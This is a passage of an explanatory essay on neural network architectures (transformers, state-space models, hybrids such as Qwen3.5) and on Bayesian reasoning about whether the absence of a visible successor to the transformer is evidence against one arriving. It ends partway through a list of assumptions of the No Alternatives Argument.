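# What the absence of visible candidates says about the chance of a new AI architecture

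## What an AI architecture is and what would count as replacing one

An AI architecture is the fixed plan by which a neural network processes its input. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, which researchers at Google and the University of Toronto introduced in 2017. Forecasters often argue that a successor is unlikely to arrive soon because nobody can point to a convincing candidate. That argument requires a clear definition of a successor, but people who have bet on the question have used different definitions.

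Most of the evidence on how AI improves with computing power, what it costs to run and which safety methods work comes from transformers. Projecting those trends forward assumes that the architecture won't change, so forecasters want to know how likely a replacement is. A successor might also bring a sudden jump in performance. Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told students he would bet on another architecture with as large a gain as the transformer had over earlier networks.

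### How a transformer works

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns one list of numbers into another. Some of the numbers used in these operations, called parameters, are adjustable. Training runs the network on examples and slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. The architecture determines which operations the network performs, in what order, and which earlier results each operation uses. Training data, training method and size (the number of parameters) are separate choices, so two laboratories can build the same architecture at very different sizes and train it on different text.

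A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The meaning of a word depends on other words. In "Maria set the kettle on the stove and lit it", "it" means the stove, but a network that processed each token in isolation could not determine that. Some part of the network has to carry information between positions in the text, and architectures for language differ mainly in how they do this.

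In a transformer the attention layers do it. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, compute three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token (it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results), which gives one score per pair. It divides the scores by the square root of the vectors' length, $d_k$, so that they do not grow too large, and a function called softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The token's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. For a whole text at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into the tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

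$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the kettle sentence, training might give "it" a query that matches the key of "stove", so "stove" gets most of the weight. The original model ran eight of these computations in parallel in each attention layer, because a single average blurs different relations together. When a transformer generates text, a mask prevents each token from drawing on later ones.

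A feed-forward layer follows attention and processes each position's vector separately. In the 2017 model, it expanded each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative numbers to zero, and reduced the result back to 512. A transformer is a stack of alternating attention and feed-forward layers.

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs, and one of 10,000 tokens has a hundred million. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that an attention layer takes about $n^2 d$ operations, for $n$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers, while the recurrent layers it replaced take about $n d^2$. Attention therefore takes less computation when a text has fewer tokens than the vectors have numbers, which was usually true of the sentences in translation tasks. But for a long document of 100,000 tokens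 and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the width of Alibaba's 2026 model Qwen3.5, the same formulas give attention about 24 times as many operations as recurrence. Memory use grows as well, since the model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it writes. These computing and memory requirements motivate much of the research on alternatives to the transformer.

### Networks that carry a state forward

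Before 2017, the usual network for language was recurrent. A recurrent network processes tokens in order and keeps a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers, which it recomputes at each step from the previous state and the new token. Each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text already is. But step 500 cannot begin until step 499 has finished, which wastes a graphics chip's parallel processors during training. Information from the first token also reaches the five-hundredth only if every update in between preserves it, whereas in a transformer any two tokens are one step apart.

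State-space models also carry a state, with a simpler update that engineers have used since the 1960s to describe changing systems:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. $A$ determines how much of the old state persists, $B$ how the input enters and $C$ what comes out. Early versions for deep learning used the same $A$, $B$ and $C$ for every token, which allowed fast parallel training because the whole chain of updates reduces to one fixed pattern of weights that slides along the text. But a model that applies the same rule to every token cannot keep a name and drop a filler word. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made $B$, $C$ and the step size that scales $A$ depend on the current token. This ruled out the fixed pattern, so Gu and Dao wrote a new algorithm for graphics chips to recover the speed. *From Markov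 to Laplace* (2025) describes how the later Mamba-2 multiplies the old state by a decay factor, computed afresh for every token, that ranges from near 0, where the state fades, to near 1, where it persists.

Linear attention arrives at almost the same place from the transformer's side. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the softmax score with a plain product of two transformed vectors, $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k)$. The multiplications can then happen in a different order. The layer no longer compares each query with every stored key. It adds each new pair of key and value to a running total,

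$$s_i = s_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\,v_i^{T}$$

and applies the query to that total, while a second running total keeps the weights in proportion. The cost now grows with $n$ and not with $n^2$. The running total is a hidden state, which is why the paper's title equates transformers with RNNs, recurrent neural networks. Katharopoulos and colleagues add that ordinary softmax attention fits the same form in theory, except that its $\phi$ would need infinitely many numbers.

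If Mamba-2's decay factor were always 1, its update would be a running total of this kind. Gu and Dao accordingly call linear attention a degenerate case of a linear state-space model, and researchers have since stopped keeping the two families apart with much care. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) lists Mamba-3 with Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, which both descend from linear attention, in a single class of "recurrent linear attention" architectures. (Gated DeltaNet adds a decay factor to the running total, and also a correction that removes some of what the state already holds under a key before it writes the new value.)

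Architectures do differ in whether they compress the text. Attention keeps the whole text, which takes more memory and computation as the text grows. The other designs squeeze the text into a state of fixed size, so they work only as well as that state preserves what matters. Hybrids keep some attention layers and replace the rest with another mechanism. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) measured what the attention layers contribute. General language scores hardly changed with the proportion of full attention layers, but on RULER, a test of finding items in long inputs, models without any full attention scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, against about 0.42 for models with full attention throughout. With one full attention layer for every three linear ones, most designs came close to 0.42 or passed it.

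### Candidates, successors and three sizes of change

A dominant design is one that most producers in a field have adopted and against which they measure rivals. The transformer meets both conditions. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes the largest models with openly available parameters, from DeepSeek R1 to MiniMax-M2, as transformers with variants of the original attention. In *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI examined what its Olmo Hybrid was good at by comparing it with Olmo 3, the institute's strongest transformer of that size.

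A candidate is an architecture that informed observers know about and think might replace the dominant design. The successor is the architecture that does replace it. Observers may be wrong about a candidate's prospects. They may also recognize the eventual successor as a candidate only shortly before it takes over, or not at all.

Changes to AI systems also differ in size. The smallest is a new component, which replaces one part of a system and leaves the overall design the same. For instance, many recent transformers use a mixture of experts in place of each feed-forward layer: a set of parallel feed-forward networks of which only a few run for any given token. A new architecture changes the overall design, especially how information travels between positions, as the transformer did when it removed recurrence. A new paradigm is a different way of learning. Today's models learn mostly before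 release, so a system that kept changing its parameters from experience afterward would be a new paradigm even if it were a transformer.

Change at one size can happen without change at another. In a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, Sasha Rush, a researcher at Cornell Tech, recalled giving a talk on what had changed about transformers in their first five years. He had concluded that nothing important in the core structure had changed. The progress had come from data, pre-training and various extensions. The inference from missing candidates concerns the middle size, so somebody who sees no rival to the transformer has learned little about whether a new way of training it will arrive soon.

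A component can grow into an architecture, so a difference in size can become a difference in kind. Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks, and "Attention Is All You Need" notes that researchers at the time still used it that way in all but a few cases.

### Three hard cases

Qwen3.5 is the most useful case because it is a large released model. According to the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model group, the largest version has 60 layers in 15 identical groups. Each group has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full attention layer, and a mixture of experts follows every layer. Other developers space the attention layers differently. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes Nemotron-H, which has fewer attention layers at partly irregular intervals, and Zamba2, which reuses shared attention modules along a Mamba-2 backbone.

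Such a hybrid could be classed as a transformer with a new component or as a new architecture. The 2017 paper describes the transformer as "based solely on attention mechanisms, dispensing with recurrence", but 45 of Qwen3.5's 60 layers use recurrence, so by layer count the hybrid looks like a new architecture. However, it still alternates mixing layers with feed-forward layers, and in every fourth layer each token can draw on all the earlier ones. The RULER results suggest that exact recall depends largely on those few layers, which makes the hybrid look more like an efficient transformer. It is better to treat it as an intermediate case and to state whether any probability of replacement counts hybrids as replacements.

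Existing labels don't settle whether a hybrid model counts as a transformer. Qwen's model card refers to "linear attention heads" in the Gated DeltaNet layers, and Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* calls the mechanism a variant of linear attention. NVIDIA distributes a compressed copy of the same model, and its model page says the model uses "an optimized transformer architecture". Academic papers tend to emphasize the difference between hybrids and transformers. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) contrasts hybrids with "pure transformers" and calls the non-attention layers recurrent.

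Sparse attention is easier to classify. A sparse-attention model computes scores for only some of the pairs, such as those within a window of nearby tokens. Vaswani and colleagues proposed this for very long inputs. With a window of $r$ tokens, the computation falls from $n^2 d$ to $r n d$, but distant tokens then need up to about $n/r$ steps to influence each other instead of one. Queries, keys, values and softmax all remain, so this is a new component. The exception is a model in which sparse attention is the only attention left and recurrent layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* tests such hybrids, with five linear-attention layers for each layer that has a window of 2,048 tokens. No layer in them has access to the whole text, and memory use stays constant as the text grows. These hybrids are much further from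 the 2017 design than Qwen3.5 is.

The third case is a transformer trained by a new method. In diffusion, a model learns to restore a corrupted text or image over several passes, whereas a standard language model learns to predict the next token. If the network that does the restoring consists of attention and feed-forward layers, its architecture is still a transformer. Raschka lists text diffusion among the alternatives to standard language models, and it may be one as a product. Whether the new training method is a big enough change to count as a new paradigm is a separate question.

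### Written tests for replacement

The best-known test is a bet between Rush and Jonathan Frankle, whom Rush introduced on the podcast as a Harvard professor. They bet on whether "a Transformer-like model" will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, a proposition reproduced in *Is attention all you need?* on the prediction-market site Manifold. Frankle bet that it will. Rush bet against it because he had become interested in S4, a state-space model that preceded Mamba, and wanted to be optimistic about exploration in science. He said on the podcast that he expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid major changes, and he thought they might do so even if a suitable architecture existed.

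The proposition depends on the term "Transformer-like", which it does not define. One trader on Manifold complained that the wager's page gave no details and asked whether mixtures of experts count. Another reported asking Rush, who said they do as long as the expert is a transformer. A trader's question about hybrids got no clear ruling. When the podcast's host, Chris Potts, asked about diffusion, Rush said he was not sure whether a diffusion model made mostly of transformer blocks would count and that he would have to talk to Frankle. The forecasting site Metaculus runs its own version, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), whose title uses "transformer models" instead of "Transformer-like". The difference matters for a hybrid, which is surely like a transformer but only arguably is one.

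A second market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, has much more detailed terms. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) A model qualifies as a transformer if attention layers perform most of its "inter-token information mixing", the movement of information between positions. Linear attention counts as attention, but recurrence, convolution and state-space operations do not (the examples given are Mamba, RWKV and S4). A hybrid qualifies if attention accounts for more than half of the mixing, measured by parameter count in the relevant layers. If that remains unclear, the market is resolved using the developer's description.

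This definition is precise, but it divides what researchers now treat as one family. If the hybrid with five linear layers to one windowed layer uses Gated DeltaNet, which its users call linear attention, every layer counts as attention and the model qualifies as a transformer. With Mamba-3 in the linear layers instead, it doesn't qualify, even though *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* puts both mechanisms in the same class and uses them in the same layer positions. Qwen3.5's classification also depends on whether Gated DeltaNet counts as attention. If it does, the model qualifies. If it counts as recurrence, the model qualifies only if each full attention layer has more than three times as many parameters as each of the other layers.

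Parameter count is also a poor measure of mixing, because the number of weights in a layer doesn't show how much the model relies on it. The clause on mixtures of experts includes them when the experts "use attention-based processing". Read literally, this would not cover models such as Qwen3.5, whose experts are in the feed-forward position, where there is no attention. The market's creator presumably meant to include them.

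The table applies the 2017 description and the two bets to the hard cases, with a pure Mamba model for comparison. Entries marked "probably" are interpretations of terms that nobody has ruled on.

| Is it still a transformer? | By the 2017 description | Under the Rush–Frankle wager | Under Manifold's AGI question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5: three Gated DeltaNet layers to one of full attention | No, recurrence has returned | Probably | Yes, if Gated DeltaNet counts as linear attention |
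| The same layout with Mamba layers | No | Probably | Probably not |
| Transformer with sparse attention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transformer trained by diffusion | Yes | Rush was unsure | Yes |
| Pure Mamba model | No | No | No |

If hybrids with Mamba layers came to dominate the field in 2027, a forecaster who had predicted a replacement could claim to be right under the AGI question's definition, and one who had predicted that Transformer-like models would stay dominant could claim the same under the wager's definition.

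The tests also differ in what a new architecture has to achieve. A dominant design changes when most producers adopt another one. The wager depends on which architecture leads the benchmarks on a single day, and the AGI market depends on the design of a single model. Rush could win the wager if one laboratory took the lead with a network unlike the transformer, even if every competitor went on building transformers. Conversely, most developers might move to a recurrent model that was far cheaper to run but slightly worse on benchmarks. The transformer would no longer be the dominant design, but Frankle would still win.

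## When not seeing a candidate is evidence against a replacement

Suppose a forecaster has defined replacement and chosen a horizon of ten years. If a successor were going to displace the transformer in that time, informed observers would probably recognize it as a candidate by now. They see no convincing candidate, so a replacement within ten years is less likely than it would otherwise be.

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) starts from a stricter form of this argument, given by the philosopher Douglas Walton: if the claim were true, I would have evidence for it; I have none; so the claim is false. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only as certain as its first premise. Nobody can be certain of spotting a successor years ahead, so a forecaster who sees no candidate can conclude only that a successor is less likely, not that none is coming.

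The weaker version also requires convincing candidates to be rarer when no replacement is coming than when one is, a premise people rarely state. Researchers often propose rivals to the transformer, and a rival can look promising for years and still come to nothing. If promising rivals were equally common whether or not a replacement was coming, seeing none would be equally surprising in both cases and would not be evidence for either.

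### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and the likelihood ratio

Two numbers express these premises. The detection rate, $d$, is the chance that a candidate is visible now, given that a replacement will happen within the horizon. The false-alarm rate, $f$, is the chance that a candidate is visible now, given that no replacement will happen within the horizon. Let $R$ stand for a replacement within the horizon and $N$ for the observation that no candidate is visible. Then

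$$P(N\mid R)=1-d,\qquad P(N\mid \neg R)=1-f$$

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each hypothesis after the observation:

$$P(R\mid N)=\frac{P(N\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(N)},\qquad P(\neg R\mid N)=\frac{P(N\mid \neg R)\,P(\neg R)}{P(N)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes $P(N)$ and leaves

$$\frac{P(R\mid N)}{P(\neg R\mid N)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)}\times\frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of a replacement after the observation. The prior odds are the odds before it, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio below 1 lowers the probability of a replacement, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) uses the same rule for missing evidence of any kind.

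Suppose a forecaster starts from a 20% chance of replacement within the horizon (odds of 1 to 4). In 1,000 situations like this one, a replacement would be coming in 200 and not in the other 800. The table shows how many of these situations would have no visible candidate, using three pairs of rates, with one rate in each pair for when a replacement is coming and one for when it isn't. All the inputs are illustrative.

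| $d$ | $f$ | Replacement coming, none visible | No replacement coming, none visible | Likelihood ratio | Probability of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 40 | 560 | 0.29 | 6.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 40 | 240 | 0.67 | 14.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 140 | 640 | 0.88 | 17.9% |

In the first row, a replacement follows in 40 of the 600 situations with no visible candidate, or 6.7%. The second row has the same detection rate, but the chance of a replacement when no candidate is visible is more than twice as high, because a field that usually produces promising candidates that fail would rarely be without a candidate, whether or not a replacement was coming. In the third row, observers would miss most successors, so not seeing one hardly changes the forecast.

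The same rates determine how much seeing a candidate should change a forecaster's estimate. In the first row, the chance of seeing one is 40%, and seeing one would raise the probability of replacement from 20% to 40%. Seeing none lowers it to 6.7%. Weighted by the chance of each observation, these two probabilities average to the original 20%, as they must for any consistent set of beliefs. Someone who would not have raised the estimate after seeing a strong rival therefore has no grounds for lowering it when no rival appears.

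### How far the probability can fall

If $d$ is at least as large as $f$, then $1-d$ is no larger than $1-f$. The likelihood ratio is at most 1, and absence leaves the probability no higher than the prior. There is also a lower limit. Since $1-f$ cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot be smaller than $1-d$, whatever the false-alarm rate. Together these give

$$(1-d)\times\text{prior odds}\;\le\;\text{posterior odds}\;\le\;\text{prior odds}$$

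With a prior of 20% and $d=0.8$, the chance of a replacement when no candidate is visible lies between 4.8% and 20%. The lower end applies only if convincing candidates never appear without a replacement following, and the upper end applies if $f$ is also 0.8. So a forecaster who is 80% sure that a successor would be visible, but doesn't know the false-alarm rate, can't say whether absence should cut the estimate by three quarters or leave it unchanged. To get from 20% to below 1%, the detection rate $d$ must exceed 0.96 even with no false alarms, and with $f=0.5$ it must reach about 0.98.

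How early past successors became visible is evidence about $d$, and the number of rivals that never took over is evidence about $f$. But forecasters can't choose the two rates separately, because both depend on how convincing a rival has to be before it counts as a candidate. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) describes the same trade-off for tests in general: a criterion that catches more true cases also lets in more false ones. If any published rival counts, $d$ is high, but so is $f$, and Mamba is already a visible candidate in 2026. If a rival counts only once it has matched the best transformers at full size, there may well be no candidates, but a real successor might also fail that standard until shortly before it took over.

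A forecaster can easily switch standards mid-argument, using the demanding one to claim that no convincing rival exists and the lenient one to claim that we would surely have noticed something by now. Combining them gives a much lower probability than either standard supports. The definition of replacement also has to stay fixed. If hybrids count as replacements, a released model such as Qwen3.5 is at least a candidate, and the premise that none is visible is false. If hybrids don't count, the prior has to be for the rarer event of a network that drops attention entirely or almost entirely.

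### Could silence be a warning?

Mathematically, $f$ can exceed $d$, in which case the likelihood ratio is above 1 and not seeing a candidate makes a replacement more likely. With $d=0.5$ and $f=0.6$, the 20% prior rises to 23.8%. Young and colleagues give an everyday example in which a person accuses a partner of an affair and the partner says nothing. A faithful partner would probably have denied it, so the silence is more likely if the accusation is true.

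For architectures, the obvious way this could happen is through secrecy, since laboratories might stop publishing about a design as soon as it began to work. But hiding only the successor would leave $d$ roughly equal to $f$, because unsuccessful rivals would still appear in public. For $d$ to fall below $f$, work on the hidden design would also have to draw away the researchers who would otherwise have published rivals. That is possible, but a forecaster would need some evidence for it, such as a fall in publications from groups that used to work on alternatives.

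Without such evidence, the reasoning can become an excuse for believing the same thing whatever happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, on the site Read the Sequences, discusses an example from a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, later governor of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of subversive activity by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". The lack of sabotage would be evidence of a plan only if people who planned sabotage were more likely to have committed none so far than people who planned nothing. But people who plan no sabotage almost never commit any, so in the notation above $f$ was close to zero and $d$ could not have been much lower.

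### What the search could have found

The detection rate depends on the search. In Stephens's example, someone who looks at fresh snow around a cabin and sees no bear tracks has evidence that no bear has visited. Someone who never looks has almost no chance of seeing tracks whether or not a bear came, so seeing none is not evidence either way. The same is true for someone who looks but shares the cabin with a friend who covers up every track. Stephens concludes that absence of evidence is evidence of absence whenever the person has searched and the missing evidence would have been more likely if the claim were true. He adds that this shows only that the claim becomes less likely, not by how much.

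A search can also be unable to find what it is looking for. *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (Sober, 2009) discusses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone fishes in a lake with a net and finds that every fish in the catch is more than ten inches long. This looks like good evidence that the lake has no shorter fish. If half of them were shorter, the chance that ten fish caught at random would all be long is about one in a thousand. Then the fisher learns that the holes in the net are too wide to hold anything under ten inches. The catch is therefore no evidence about shorter fish, because the net would have brought up only long ones whatever lived in the lake.

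A search for new architectures can have gaps of this kind. Large training runs are expensive, so researchers usually compare new designs at small sizes first. These comparisons would miss a design whose advantage appeared only in very large models, or one that ran badly on today's chips but well on another kind. Having many researchers adds little to $d$ for successors like these, because $d$ depends more on whether their tests could detect the successor than on how many people are searching.

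Ordinary searches have the same limit. Brown and Key (2019), in *You look but do not find*, begin with someone who thinks the house keys may be on a bookshelf, looks, and sees only books. Keys in front of the books would be hard to miss, so the person can reasonably conclude that they aren't there. But if the keys could have slipped down behind the books, failing to see them from the doorway is almost no evidence that they didn't. The person should rule out only the places where the keys would have been visible. Similarly, a survey of published papers can be strong evidence against a successor that is already in the literature but very weak evidence against one that a laboratory has kept private or that nobody has thought of yet.

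Two species believed extinct show how much this can matter. Cook (2011) points out that people believe the dodo is extinct because nobody has seen one in three centuries, which is overwhelming evidence. Scientists also believed that the coelacanth, a fish they knew only from fossils, had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. A surviving dodo would have been easier to find because it was a large flightless bird on a single island, while the coelacanth lived in deep water, where few people had looked.

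When detection is unlikely, finding something can be much stronger evidence than not finding it. Sober's main example is the search for fossils of forms intermediate between two species. Few animals fossilize and fewer are found, so a missing intermediate is only slight evidence against common ancestry, while finding one can be strong evidence for it. With illustrative rates of $d=0.05$ and $f=0.001$, a find would multiply the odds by 50, and an empty search would multiply them by 0.95. A forecaster in that position should keep watching for candidates, because seeing one would change the forecast a great deal, but should not read much into their absence.

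In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer argues that cases from the sciences of the deep past count against the probabilistic account. On the version he criticizes, absence of evidence is evidence of absence when researchers strongly expect to find evidence. Yet geologists appeal to missing evidence even though they seldom strongly expect to find any. He proposes that such appeals are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The likelihood ratio avoids part of this objection, since it requires only that $d$ exceed $f$, and a small difference produces weak evidence. Brewer's proposal may describe well what a geologist gains from the appeal, but it is less useful to a forecaster who has to decide whether to lower a probability from 20% to 18% or to 7%.

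### Hahn and Oaksford on arguments from ignorance

People accept some arguments from missing evidence, such as the claim that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. Textbooks on reasoning have long treated all such arguments as a mistake, which they call the argument from ignorance. Their usual example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't". The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn set out to explain why people accept the first argument but not the second. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) holds that the textbook examples are weak inductive arguments, not unsound ones. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) extends the approach to other supposed fallacies, including begging the question.

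*A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) summarizes an account in which the strength of an argument depends on how probable the conclusion was beforehand and how much more likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. In the case of a drug test, sensitivity is the chance that the test shows a toxic effect if the drug is toxic, which corresponds to $d$. Selectivity is the chance that it shows none if the drug is harmless, which corresponds to $1-f$. Ten careful trials without side effects are good evidence that a drug is harmless, because a toxic drug would probably have caused some. The ghost argument fails because nobody has a test that would reliably detect ghosts, and because ghosts were improbable to begin with.

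This account also explains why a positive finding usually persuades more than a negative one. Hahn and colleagues show that, starting from even odds, a positive finding is more persuasive whenever selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. The third row of the earlier table meets both conditions. From a prior of 50%, seeing a candidate would give 60% confidence that a replacement was coming, while seeing none would give 53% confidence that no replacement was coming.

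In the 2004 experiment, participants read short dialogues in which one character tried to convince another of a claim, such as that a drug had no side effects. The researchers varied whether the evidence came from one study or 50, how strongly the listener already believed the claim, and whether the argument was positive or negative. All three factors affected ratings as the theory predicts. But the experiment covered only two topics, and the difference between one study and 50 is hard to overlook.

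Hahn and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments at Cardiff University. In the first, 73 students and staff read dialogues on four public issues, including the privatization of transport, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. Ratings averaged 4.47 when the listener was already "fairly convinced" and 4.32 when the listener "sort of" believed the claim. The reliability of the source mattered far more, with arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaging 5.58 and those from an unreliable one, such as interviews with passersby, averaging 3.21. The negative dialogues are an imperfect test of silence, because a research body that calls privatization harmful has given evidence, which is different from looking for benefits and finding none.

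The second experiment came closer to the ghost example, where the lack of a denial is taken as evidence that something exists. Hahn and colleagues compare this with a staff picnic whose organizer reports that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is a good reason to expect him if everyone, including Smith, has replied, but no reason if nobody has. They use the term "epistemic closure" for the degree to which a source would contain the relevant information. Each of the 72 undergraduates judged arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, newspaper archives and a train timetable. Both kinds of argument from silence were weaker than a direct positive statement, but their strength varied with the source. For the library, participants gave 6.16 to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not list it as missing, and 4.0 to the inference that it was absent because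 it was not listed as present.

These ratings measure what people find persuasive. They do not show that people adjust their beliefs by the right amount, or that Bayes' theorem is the right standard, which rests on the mathematics of probability. They are useful here because they separate factors that ordinary talk about missing candidates mixes together, one of which is closure. Published research is like the organizer's inbox, and a laboratory that keeps its experiments private is like a colleague who has not replied. The more of the relevant work happens in such laboratories, the less a forecaster can conclude from what appears in public.

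Hahn and colleagues also reject the common practice of ending the discussion by saying that whoever believes in a thing has the burden of proving it. They argue that "shifting the burden of proof" only labels arguments as weak and doesn't explain why they are weak. Somebody who predicts a new architecture and can't name one has failed to give one kind of reason for the prediction. How much this should lower the prediction's probability depends on whether anyone could have named the architecture.

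Silence from an interested party needs separate treatment. Young and colleagues tested how people interpret it by asking 325 British participants to read eight dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. The politician was either the finance minister or a junior member of parliament, spoke either in Parliament, where lying was illegal, or in the street, and was asked a question that invited either good news or bad news. Participants took silence as a sign of failure when the politician would have wanted to report success, and more so when the politician was better informed or had stronger reasons to be accurate. A Bayesian model predicted these judgments using starting beliefs from a separate group of 49 people. Its predictions accounted for about 98% of the variation between the eight average ratings, which is impressive, although eight is a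 small number of averages to predict.

If a company has promised investors a replacement for the transformer and then publishes no results, its silence is evidence against its design. Silence means little from a company that treats its architecture as a trade secret, because it would be quiet either way. Weak praise can also be evidence against a design. In a paper on being "damned by faint praise", Hahn and colleagues model how mild approval can make people think worse of someone when they expected to hear more. If the advocates of a rival architecture report only that it is cheaper to run, an observer can reasonably wonder about its quality.

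### Repeated silence and distant horizons

The transformer is nearly ten years old, but the years without a visible successor should not be counted as independent pieces of evidence. With $d=0.8$ and $f=0.3$, one year of absence multiplies the odds of a replacement by 0.29. Applying that factor ten times would turn a 20% forecast into about one in a million, which is too low to be believable.

Successive years without a visible candidate are not independent evidence, partly because a candidate visible in one year is usually still visible in the next, so this year's look at the field mostly repeats last year's. Older observations also concern an earlier period. Seeing no candidate in 2018 was evidence against a replacement in the early 2020s. We now know that none took place then, so the 2018 observation adds little about the 2030s.

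Shared blind spots matter even more. Suppose a replacement is coming, with an even chance that current methods cannot detect it at all. If they can, each year's search has an independent 80% chance of finding it. The chance that one year's search finds nothing is then $0.5+0.5\times0.2=0.6$. The chance that ten years of searching find nothing is $0.5+0.5\times0.2^{10}$, or just over 50%, because repeated searches never find the undetectable kind. Multiplying 0.6 by itself for ten years would wrongly give 0.6%. Even with no false alarms, ten years without a candidate could therefore lower a 20% forecast only to 11.1%. Participants in the 2004 experiment were right to trust 50 studies more than one, as long as the 50 did not all use the same faulty test. A long record of finding nothing is more informative about how often candidates appear, or about how many alternatives exist, which is the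 subject of the no-alternatives theorem.

The absence of a visible candidate today is also much better evidence about the next few years than about later ones. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Hsu, Horng and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes between concluding, when something fails to appear, that it never happens and concluding that it can happen but hasn't yet. The paper's Bayesian analysis predicts that an absence should count for more the less probable it was. A successor due to take over in 15 years may not exist yet, so an observer should expect not to see it now.

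Not seeing a candidate is evidence mainly against a replacement within the lead time, which is the number of years between a successor becoming visible and becoming dominant. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the lead time is four years and that a 20% chance of replacement is spread evenly over the next ten, with 8 percentage points in the first four years and 12 in the remaining six. Suppose also that the probability of seeing a candidate is 80% if the replacement is due within four years and 30% otherwise, when any candidate would be a false alarm. If no candidate is visible, the chance of a replacement in the first four years drops from 8% to 2.4%. The chance of one in the following six years rises slightly, from 12% to 12.7%, because some of the probability removed from the first four years shifts to later ones. The total therefore falls only from 20% to 15.2%. Over longer horizons,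 more of the possible replacements lie beyond the lead time, so the overall detection rate approaches the false-alarm rate and the absence of a candidate becomes weaker evidence. On the same assumptions, the likelihood ratio is 0.71 for ten years, 0.86 for 20 and 0.93 for 40, where 1 would mean no evidence either way.

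## What a failed search says about how many alternatives exist

A forecaster who sees no candidate might conclude that no architecture better than the transformer exists, or that no architecture will replace it within the forecast period. These claims are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other. A better design could exist and stay undiscovered for fifty years, so that the forecast is right and the claim about existence is wrong. Less plausibly, the transformer could be the best design possible, and a worse one could still replace it because a large chip maker happened to favor that design.

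Detection rates are relevant only to the forecast, because an architecture that nobody has discovered leaves no visible signs. The evidence about whether one exists is that people have searched and failed to find one. Philosophers of science have tried to work out how strong this kind of evidence is, mostly in physics.

### The No Alternatives Argument

Present technology is far from able to test string theory directly. Some physicists trust the theory anyway, partly because years of effort have produced no other theory that does the same job. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, asked whether that can be a good reason to trust a theory. Eva and Hartmann (2017) summarize the argument in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*. A theory H satisfies several desirable conditions, and despite much effort scientists have found no other theory that satisfies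 them too. The argument concludes that this is one good reason in favor of H, not that H has no alternatives.

The obstacle is that a theory about particles predicts nothing about what physicists will fail to think of. Dawid and colleagues connect the two through the number of alternatives, $Y$. An alternative has to meet the same theoretical constraints as H, fit the existing data and make distinguishable predictions about future experiments. $F$ is the observation that scientists have not found one. $T$ is the claim that H is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. A fourth variable, $D$, is the difficulty of the problem, which also covers how clever the scientists are and what computers, experiments and mathematics they have. The proof needs five assumptions:

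1. For someone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failure to find one would carry no further information about whether H is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make H more likely to be adequate.
5. There are at least two numbers of alternatives, both with some probability, such that the smaller number makes H strictly more likely to be adequate and, at some level of difficulty, makes failure strictly more likely.

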